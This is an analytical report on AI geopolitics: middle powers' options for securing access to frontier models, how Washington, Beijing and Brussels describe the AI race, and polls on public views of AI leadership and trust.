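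So the trap seems real, but only for companies that let their alternatives disappear. Caffarra says that open models have greatly narrowed the gap with the American ones. If so, a toolmaker that controls its own data and keeps its software compatible with an open model retains most of its €60 million alternative. That takes good engineers and some money, and many small manufacturers are short of both.

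Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that trying to do without American AI is the greater danger. Small differences between models could decide which businesses win, much as microseconds do in high-speed trading. In its view, middle powers cannot catch up, because the leaders keep accelerating. A national champion also fails slowly, while its government protects it by making everyone else use its products. Leicht illustrates this with a joke that French civil servants give up and telephone after spending the first five minutes of every meeting logging into the state's substitute for Zoom.

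In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Leicht says middle powers could end up on the periphery if they build their own models or close their markets, and so neglect the industries that would make them valuable to the United States. Leicht would rather they bought the best American AI on good terms and kept a weaker model, such as one of Mistral's, as a shared fallback.

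This plan, which Leicht set out in February, depends entirely on the United States being a tolerable supplier. In June, *The Moonshot* conceded that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI", though Leicht still preferred a deal if the allies could get one. The claim about small differences is also shaky, because high-speed trading is an unusual business. A hospital, by contrast, does not lose all its patients to one in Boston that treats them slightly more efficiently.

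The four disagree mainly about how much more useful the best models will be and whether anyone can hold an American supplier to its promises. *Europe 2031* and Leicht expect a large advantage and argue that Europe can bargain for a share of it. Caudron expects a small one. Caffarra's argument is mostly about the promises, and would still apply if the American models were much better. The measured lag of three to nine months supports Caudron's view for most office work and Leicht's for cyber defence, which suggests that a government shouldn't have one policy for both.

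### Building one together

No middle power can match the United States or China alone. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that middle powers can keep a real choice between the two if they act together. It favours sharing capacity and bargaining jointly over self-sufficiency, and identifies robots and industrial AI as the most realistic opportunity.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more ambitious, arguing that Europe and its partners could produce frontier models within a few years by pooling the computing power they have or could soon get, though keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. It also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes people from other countries who have settled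 in the United States and don't plan to leave.

The money is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Leicht's $500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year, about half a per cent of the combined yearly output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht thinks are the most likely to join. Governments have paid for strategic industries before, as several in Europe did with Airbus.

The politics are harder. The project would need American chips, and probably American coding agents at first, so Washington could stop it early. Washington could also try to get a member to leave by offering it cheap chips and guaranteed access. Leicht would therefore make every country pay in at the start, with no refunds. Leicht guesses that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost. Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen and would support it only if attempts to negotiate access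 failed.

Brookings' version is much more plausible. Ten governments could share a large computing centre and a decent fallback model without betting $500 billion on overtaking OpenAI. They would need to agree beforehand who gets the processors in a crisis, when all ten would want them.

### Chips as a bargaining counter

The research institute RAND Europe (2025) advises the EU to aim for "strategic indispensability", or control of things that others cannot do without. The Netherlands has this kind of control through ASML, but several countries could also combine their strengths. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, cites a list by Judith Dada, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*. The list adds South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Each gives only fragile leverage alone, but together they might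 be enough to trade for a guaranteed supply of American AI.

The obvious bargain is for the allies to keep supplying chip-making equipment to the United States and its partners in return for the right to buy a fixed share of the chips. Leicht thinks the allies could also threaten to slow deliveries or sell more to China, though such a threat works best if they never have to carry it out. Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou after years in which the United States could degrade or deny its GPS signal. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even friends will pay for a substitute if they can't trust the supplier. American companies would have the same reason to look for a substitute for ASML, though building one might take them more than a decade.

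In *Europe 2031*, ASML becomes a liability because it gives the US government something to seize. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* objects that this follows from treating AI as a race with a single ranking that ignores Europe's market and industry. The objection seems right about seizure, but US pressure on the Dutch government is much less far-fetched, since the US has pressed it for years to limit ASML's sales to China.

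### Promises of access

Countries with no such chokepoint could offer land and electricity. In a deal Leicht calls *compute-for-access*, a country lets a developer build a large data centre, and the developer promises local customers the same models at the same time as Americans. Leicht thinks offering a gigawatt within one to two years would be a good basis for such a deal, and favours signing it with the company instead of the US government. The company would then have its own reasons to lobby Washington against a cut-off.

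The chance to build quickly may attract data centre developers more than subsidies do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than doubling its electricity price would. Europe can't easily make its power as cheap as America's, but it could issue permits faster if voters let it.

Such a promise of equal treatment would have been useless in June, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. A country would also have to host a large share of the world's computing power before others hesitated to cut it off. Europe 2031 reasons that companies and governments would think twice about cutting off a continent with half the world's computing power, but the EU has less than 5 per cent, and the paper's target is only 15 per cent.

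Woodward and Rogoyski also want agreements between governments, with published reasons for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and compensation. These would be clearly better than an unexplained letter on a Friday afternoon, but compensation comes late. In 2024 an arbitration tribunal awarded the German company Uniper more than €13 billion for gas that Russia's Gazprom had failed to deliver. The award did not help Germans who had worried about heating their homes two winters earlier. A government should therefore keep a fallback model even with an excellent contract.

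### Would a French laboratory protect Portugal or Kenya?

Mistral, the French AI company, is not close to the frontier now. *Mistral AI is Europe’s Last Chance*, published by Letters from Prometheus, predicts that a French data centre expected to reach 1.4 gigawatts in 2030 will be only medium-sized by then. It proposes a joint fund so that other European countries can own part of Mistral.

Portugal would gain real protection, because EU law generally forbids members to restrict exports to each other, and Portugal has a vote in the EU and can go to its court. But the law has an exception for public security, and governments under pressure have stretched it. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, France requisitioned face masks and Germany banned exports of protective equipment, even to Italy. The European Commission got the restrictions between members lifted in weeks. That is much better than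 Portugal could expect from Washington or Beijing, but weeks is a long time for a hospital under cyberattack.

The French laboratory would not be fully independent either, because Washington could still deny it chips. Portugal might also be pressed to choose the European model even if it were worse. If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth, using a model a year behind lowers output by about 1 per cent, or roughly €3 billion a year for Portugal. Keeping the French model in reserve would cost far less than making everyone use it. For the same reason, a copy of the weights on a computer in Lisbon would probably protect Portugal better than a small shareholding in Paris.

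Kenya would have no vote, no court to appeal to and probably no shares. Under Leicht's plan for a joint laboratory, countries outside the core group could pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights, but Kenya could hardly afford to. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage. Kenya's best asset may be its geothermal power, which it already offers to foreign partners who want to build data centres there.

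A supplier that isn't a superpower may also put its own people first. Kenya's first Covid-19 vaccines came from a factory in India, and in the spring of 2021 India held back exports because its own people were dying. A French government that had to choose between supplying hospitals in Lyon and hospitals in Nairobi would probably do the same.

For Kenya, then, a French laboratory would mostly shift its dependence to another country. A third supplier would still help by making it harder for the other two to dictate terms. It would help far more if the laboratory published its weights, as Mistral does with some of its models, because a clinic in Nairobi could then keep a copy that France couldn't withdraw. But governments that had spent $500 billion on a frontier model might not let the laboratory give it away.

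## How Washington, Beijing and European capitals describe the race

What Portugal or Kenya can get from a foreign supplier depends partly on what the supplier's government thinks it is competing for. A government that wants to sell AI to the whole world will try to win Kenya as a customer, while one that mainly wants to reach superintelligence first may give Kenya little thought.

*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, by Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, compares 81 strategies, white papers and reports that the United States, China and the European Union published between 2016 and mid-2023. It treats each set of documents as a story, with a setting, characters and a plot.

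| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own role | The leader, under challenge | Catching up with the leader | One leader among several |
| Main rival | China | The United States, mostly by implication | China; the United States is both competitor and partner |
| Aim | To stay ahead | To be a global AI superpower by 2030 | To be competitive and known for trustworthy AI |
| What is at stake | Military superiority and a "free and open" world order | Modernisation and national "rejuvenation" | Global influence, rights and democracy |

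All three regarded competition as unavoidable. The latest documents date from a few months after ChatGPT became popular, so they show long-standing attitudes better than current policy. They also show only what each government chose to publish. The Chinese documents cover military uses less than the American ones do, which could reflect different priorities or more secrecy.

### Washington's moving finish line

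The first line of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, Asia Times reported. The administration reasons that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", meaning chips, models and applications that work together, will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. In a foreword to the plan, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

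The plan compares this with the space race, which had a clear finish line, the Moon landing of July 1969. But a country can have the largest ecosystem one year and lose that position the next, much as it can with the largest share of the car market. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, finds that governments and companies are competing for supremacy without a clear idea of what winning would look like.

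Some senior officials in the Biden administration feared that whichever country reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, said that winning meant the world running on American technology instead of Chinese. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, used similar words in *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) and called winning "non-negotiable".

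This change affects why other countries matter to Washington. If the goal is to reach AGI first, Brazil matters mainly because chips sold there might be diverted to China. A Brazilian company's choice of a Chinese model is a minor loss for the United States if the goal is to have the most customers. American policy now pursues both goals, which may be why Washington urges Brazilians to buy American AI while requiring licences for the chips they would run it on.

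In 2026, Trump spoke more often of a single winner. IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) quotes him predicting in July that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race". In September, after the heads of several American laboratories called for a slowdown, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). That remark is nearly circular and leaves unclear what the loser would lose. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, was a little more specific, saying that losing the American edge would threaten national security.

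Democrats have said much the same. President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records. The United States would therefore probably keep competing under a different president, though its methods might change.

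American statements have also become harder to interpret. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that US documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. A week later he signed an executive order to make the change, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described as the start of a new era. An American official who mentions super intelligence may therefore mean AI far more capable than any human, or ordinary AI such as a program that sorts email.

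### Who sold the story

The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim (2026) trace how technology companies have used such warnings since 2017, when China announced its plan to lead the world in AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of the four, describes their findings and is the source of most of the examples below.

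| Who | Warning | What they wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2017 | China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars of public money | One official concluded it was a sales pitch |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, 2018 | Limits on facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones | Light regulation after a scandal over users' data | Congress passed no general privacy law |
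| Alex Karp, Palantir | Either "we" own AI or China and Russia do | More military spending on AI | Contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | A Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill | The governor vetoed it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Authoritarian Chinese AI could prevail | Faster building of data centres and looser copyright rules | The Action Plan promised the first but not the second |
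| Anthropic | China could overtake the United States economically and militarily | Tighter controls on chips | Biden tightened them; Trump later relaxed some |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Freedom to sell chips abroad | Trump allowed some sales to China |

It is hard to tell how much effect the warnings had. When California's governor vetoed the safety bill, his main objection was that it covered only the most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but AI also improved greatly in those years. Still, companies kept using the argument, and they presumably would have stopped if politicians had ignored it.

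Anthropic and Nvidia agreed that there is a race but disagreed about how to win it. Anthropic wanted to stop China from buying the best chips, while Nvidia wanted to sell them to China. Each company's view suited its business. Agreeing that there is a race therefore settles very little about what to do.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, finds that since the mid-2010s the people invoking an AI arms race have mainly had commercial motives, and have mostly done so to resist regulation. People can also argue against regulation by presenting China as an example to avoid. At Senate hearings studied in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), senators heard warnings against copying China's "state-driven approach". A senator who heard both arguments might conclude that regulating AI would make the United States lose to China and also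 become more like it.

Transformer has interests here too. One of the paper's four authors edits Transformer, whose main funder also financed research groups that helped shape Biden's chip controls. But the article is more credible because it discloses this and includes the funder's role in its account.

### A sales pitch can still be true

People who believe in the race can fairly reply that a company may profit from a warning and still be right. Arms makers profited from warnings about Germany in the 1930s, and those warnings were correct. Whether the United States and China are rivals in AI depends on what the two countries are doing, regardless of who says they are rivals.

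David Feith, a former Trump administration official writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that America's advantage in computing capacity will last only if American and allied governments protect it. He points out that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek publicly complain that a shortage of advanced chips limits their ambitions. He also cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. That is around 1 to 2 per cent as much computing capacity.

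The same figures could support the opposite conclusion, that a country making so few chips is unlikely to take the lead soon, though they probably exaggerate the gap. They cover one Chinese company's production in one year, and Chinese developers also use foreign chips that they own or rent, so China's share of the world's AI computing power is much larger than its share of new chips.

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the wider debate. They searched two academic databases for the phrase "AI cold war", found 62 relevant publications published up to 2024, and added major policy documents. This method may overstate how many scholars are sceptical, because someone who takes the competition for granted has less reason to write about the phrase.

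Writers who accept the phrase argue that AI has civilian and military uses, that software is harder to contain than missiles, and that both governments are spending heavily on military AI. The Chinese army has been preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Critics answer that Americans exaggerate China's abilities, as they did with Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s, and that this benefits technology companies and defence contractors.

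Some of the critics' evidence is out of date. One source that He and Heeks cite counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, and a 2024 index of how ready governments were for AI ranked China 23rd. Both figures predate the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Americans have sometimes exaggerated their rivals' technology, but they have also been surprised by it, as they were by Sputnik in 1957.

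Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate ordinary rivalry from a race to superintelligence. Washington and Beijing are clearly rivals, since each restricts exports to the other and wants its own companies to win customers abroad. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes only the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance, which Rendall and colleagues quote him as calling "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Feith's figures on chips do little to refute him.

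American companies are also racing each other, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing if they had no Chinese rivals. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to AGI as a contest among mostly American companies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and thinks neither is under much control.

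Talk of a race can help to create one, because each government can quote the other to justify its own programme. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 said the opening line of the American plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Research cited by He and Heeks shows that China's central government also describes AI as a matter of national security to mobilise local officials and companies.

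### Beijing's race to use AI

Chinese leaders, like American ones, use the language of competition. China's 2017 plan set 2030 as the date for becoming a world leader in AI, and in October 2018 Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

But the government's main programme, AI Plus, introduced in 2024, aims to put AI into factories, farms, hospitals, schools and government offices. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a detailed version that set targets for the use of new smart devices and AI agents by people and organisations. Use should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A country can meet those targets without having the world's best model. The targets fit Jeffrey Ding's theory that the gains from technologies like AI go mainly to the countries that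 use them most widely.

China's AI Plus policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which sets priorities for the whole economy, mentions AGI once, as something to explore. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a technology useful in many industries more than a machine that surpasses humanity.

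The founders of some Chinese laboratories are more ambitious about AGI than their government. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has called AGI a key goal and that Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has expressed similar hopes. But they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both argue that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

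A single mention of AGI in a Five-Year Plan is weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, because a government with a secret plan to build superintelligence would be unlikely to publish it. The use of chips is better evidence. Such a project would need a large part of the country's scarce chips in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted attempt to gather them. That could change if American companies seemed close to a breakthrough.

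Beijing's fear of losing appears most clearly in its efforts to become self-sufficient. Chinese officials accuse Washington of "containment" and a "cold war mentality". Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, describes how DeepSeek's release of V4 in April added to a push for Chinese models that run on Chinese software and chips. Days later, China's planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. Like many Europeans, Chinese officials are afraid of relying on technology that Washington can take away.

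### Making oneself indispensable

Chinese leaders present their country as a partner for poorer ones. In 2024 China sponsored a UN resolution on helping developing countries build their AI abilities, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

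At the November 2026 summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, Xi called AI an engine of growth and promised $20 million for cooperation, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The cooperation includes new institutions for digital technology, clean energy and small businesses. Even if all the money went on AI, it would buy only about 400 to 670 processors at the per-processor price of a large cluster. A school in Indonesia is likely to gain far more from a free Chinese model than from its share of the money.

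These offers could be generous and also serve China's interests, which the academic Huang Ping has stated unusually plainly. *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI* (Wang, 2026) reports that Huang expects middle powers to be the "core markets" in the contest between Beijing and Washington. Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU all want more control over their AI, but Huang thinks they will end up relying on American or Chinese technology anyway. He therefore argues that Beijing should use the opportunity Trump has given it to make its products "indispensable" to them.

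The *South China Morning Post* published Wang's article on 12 June, hours before the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The order strengthened the case for Huang's advice.

Huang is one academic, and Beijing may not follow the advice. RAND Europe gives the EU nearly the same advice, so the wish to be indispensable is not peculiar to China. A Chinese product gives China a great deal of power over other countries only if they cannot easily replace it. Open weights fit Huang's plan badly because anyone can keep a copy. A Chinese government that took the advice seriously might prefer to sell cloud services, chips and robots that need regular support, and use the free models to attract customers.

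### European capitals: afraid of both

European leaders also talk about a race. In Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said the AI race was far from over and global leadership was still undecided. But Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found that in earlier documents the EU was content to be one leader among several. It most fears having to depend on others. In June 2026 the Commission presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty, which it defined as the ability "to develop, control and scale" critical technologies. Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) describes Europe as scrambling to depend less on both countries while lacking the chips, infrastructure and models to compete with them.

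The EU used to rely more on its rules. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, was the first comprehensive law on AI, and EU officials hoped that companies everywhere would adopt European standards to keep access to a rich market. That hope has weakened. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, and He and Heeks report that observers see a shift in Brussels from safety towards innovation. They attribute it partly to complaints from European companies and partly to pressure from Washington and American technology firms. Strict rules give Europe some influence over a foreign company only if it wants to sell there and its own government allows it to.

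On 13 November 2026 EU leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. Von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that she put the cost of technological sovereignty as a whole at €500 billion or more. The gigafactories would account for at most 6 per cent of that total.

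The Commission has described a gigafactory as having about 100,000 advanced chips. Seven would have about 700,000, less than a quarter of the 3 million that Anton Leicht thinks one project would need to reach the frontier. The seven will also serve many users, so no European laboratory could count on using all the chips. They look like a sensible way to train medium-sized models and run good open ones. At the end of November the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed going much further by raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030, EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). That is a year earlier than even *Europe 2031* suggests.

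Member states want different things from sovereignty:

- France has the EU's best-known AI company, plenty of nuclear power and a long tradition of favouring European suppliers. But much of the €109 billion of AI investment that President Macron announced in February 2025 was to come from abroad, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates.
- Germany's main concern is its factories, which need AI that works with their machines more than they need a German chatbot.
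- Ireland, which hosted the Dublin summit, is also the European home of many American technology companies. In 2024 just ten companies, most of them American multinationals, paid more than half of its corporation tax.
- Poland and the Baltic states depend on American protection against Russia, and have more to lose than France from a quarrel with Washington.
- Spain has been more relaxed about Chinese technology. In 2025 its government hired Huawei to supply storage for court-ordered wiretaps, which alarmed American politicians.

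The EU's 27 governments can easily agree that Europe should depend less on others, but they will find it harder to agree on whose technology to give up first. An Irish minister may worry that a rule favouring European suppliers will drive Google away, while a French minister may support the rule for that very reason.

Britain has tried to be the American laboratories' closest foreign friend. Its government said in January 2025 that it wanted to be an AI maker and not just a taker. A month later Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI in Paris that France, India and China all supported. In September 2025 it signed a technology agreement with Washington, which the Americans suspended three months later in a trade dispute. Unlike most customers, Britain has something to offer American companies, which value the tests run by its AI Security Institute. Friendship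 may have helped Britain to see some models early, but it did not protect Britain's access when Washington refused to exempt it from the June order.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026, around the time their officials held the first AI dialogue under Trump. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump, who had written online that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", seemed to oppose new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China's account, summarised in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), added that the two sides could continue their dialogue and work together to prevent misuse.

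They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. Trump told the assembled leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. IANS quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, has "globalist" instead of "robust". Opposing all strong regulation might leave everyone less safe. If Trump opposes only global rules, he might still regulate American companies, but he would be rejecting the kind of rules that other countries could help write.

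The two governments' accounts of the private meeting also differ. The Chinese account is a report from the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026). In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump names "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The report mentions no agreement about weapons.

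The American account came the next day from the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with super intelligence, and that it should not act on its own in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip and said competition between the two countries would not affect it. But he also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

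Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders talked about superintelligence without defining it. Since Washington now uses that name for all AI, the promise could cover every drone that recognises its own targets, or only a future system that nobody has built. "Involved" is just as vague. An officer who approves a list of targets every 86 seconds is involved, but that may not be much of a safeguard.

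A better precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That was also only a statement, with no inspections, but it concerned a specific decision and both governments confirmed it in writing. The new American rule on China's use of data centres abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The two governments can evidently discuss safety while competing as hard as before, which is mildly encouraging.

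### Incumbent, challenger, customer

Much of what Washington, Beijing and European capitals say about the AI race follows from their positions in it. The United States is ahead, so its politicians talk about keeping a lead and resist international rules that would mostly bind American companies. China is behind at the frontier but strong in manufacturing and open models, so its leaders talk about using AI widely, sharing it and ending restrictions on chips. The EU buys most of its advanced AI from others, so its leaders worry about suppliers and try to influence them through the rules of the European market.

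We can test this explanation by looking at fields where the positions are reversed. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, and American companies are their customers. American politicians sound remarkably like European ones on this subject, as the House committee chairs did in November when they warned about dependence on Chinese models. Likewise, China sounds more like an incumbent in rare earths, where it dominates and has used export licences as a weapon.

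A country's position in the race does not fully explain how it describes the race. The United States was ahead under both Biden and Trump, but the two administrations had different ideas of what winning meant. France and Ireland are both customers, but they disagree about how much that matters. We also cannot tell from China's position whether Xi means it when he says that AI must stay under human control. As a challenger, China gains from anything that slows the leader down, but the Communist Party also has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody controls.

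Most countries do not fit any of the three roles neatly. He and Heeks found very little research on how governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America see the rivalry, although the African Union adopted its own AI strategy in 2024. South Korea buys American models but makes memory chips that the Americans need. An adviser to its president has promoted "sovereign AI" as something Korea could offer to countries wary of both superpowers. Earlier research that He and Heeks cite found that Southeast Asian governments avoided taking sides over Huawei's 5G equipment. They weighed cost against security, and each reached a slightly different decision.

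If China's leaders talk about sharing because China is behind, that talk is a weak reason to prefer China, since they may stop once it is ahead and might start to speak of unchallenged dominance instead. Likewise, an American government that had fallen behind might return to favouring open models and international rules. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta would therefore do well to ask both countries for things that are hard to take back, such as downloadable weights, trained engineers and computers on its own soil, while both still want its business.

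## What publics believe, and when a national viewpoint is a bias

Polls suggest that Americans have mixed feelings about winning the AI race, although American and Chinese leaders talk as though their citizens badly want to win it. Polls also suggest that people in many other countries think China is already ahead.

### Who people think is winning

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. The countries were Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, Britain, the United States, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam (GZERO Media, *AI becomes a top global concern*). *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in 11 of them saw China as the leader. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. In Germany, only 23 per cent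 thought the United States was ahead.

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* says a "clear majority" in each of the 11 countries chose China. That is probably too strong. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* puts the share in Canada, Britain and France at no less than 40 per cent, so China could have come first there without winning a majority.

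If these people meant that China has the best models, they were wrong, because the best Chinese models are three to nine months behind. But the question was about "capability and innovation", and someone who thought of robots or cheap apps could reasonably have chosen China.

Americans gave very different answers to two pollsters, Pew Research Center and Public First, in the same month. Pew asked 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June which country was more advanced in developing AI, and published the results in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The figure for Americans who told Public First they didn't know comes from the technology site Futurism.

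| Americans' answer | Public First | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is ahead | 51% | 12% |
| China is ahead | 24% | 36% |
| About equal | – | 18% |
| Don't know or not sure | 25% | 33% |

Pew let people say the two countries were equal, but that option can't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone who chose it had chosen the United States instead, the US share would have been only 30 per cent. The rest must come from the wording or from how each firm found its respondents. Because so many people are unsure, a small change in the question may well change the answer.

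### Whom people trust with AI

Pew also asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) draws on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. The results below are from Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. Each median is the figure for the middle country, so Greece counts as much as India.

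| | Median trust | Median distrust | More trusting | Less trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | Germany, Netherlands | Mexico, Argentina, Brazil |
| United States | 37% | 48% | Nigeria, Israel, India, Kenya | Most of Europe |
| China | 27% | 60% | Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Indonesia | Japan (7%), United States (13%) |

The question was about regulating AI, so the answers don't show who people want to build the best AI. Someone could trust the European Union to regulate chatbots while doubting that Europe will ever make a good one. Kenyans and Nigerians tended to trust both the United States and China, which is consistent with their countries' hopes of doing business with both.

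Pew repeated the survey between February and June 2026 with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the EU. None of these places was in the 2025 survey. China's poor result that year may therefore be partly due to the choice of countries, ten of which were European.

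Public First asked about trust in models rather than rules, and found that people trusted models from their own country most. Among foreign suppliers, Japan had the highest net score (trust minus distrust) at +22, compared with +16 for the United States and −8 for China. Japan has no leading frontier developer, so its score probably reflects the reputation of the country, or of its cars and cameras, more than experience with Japanese AI.

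People also often use AI models they say they distrust. More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents said it was important to keep their data in their own country. But most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway, The Next Web reports.

In Pew's 2025 results, people's trust in a country to regulate AI closely follows how much they like that country. Among Turks who viewed the United States favourably, 57 per cent trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those who viewed it unfavourably. For China, the figures were 55 and 21 per cent. Turkey's national interests can't explain these gaps, because both groups live in Turkey. Some people may have come to dislike a country because they distrusted its government, but probably few did so because of its AI rules.

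### How much Americans want to lead

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 43 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) sounds much more enthusiastic. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72 per cent chose 6 or more. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to the idea that the United States must win, but only 37 per cent chose 10. In both surveys, about three-quarters of Americans think leading matters, and around four in ten think it matters a great deal.

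Americans' views differ by age and party, however. Pew found that 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over thought leading was extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. So did 54 per cent of Republicans, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats.

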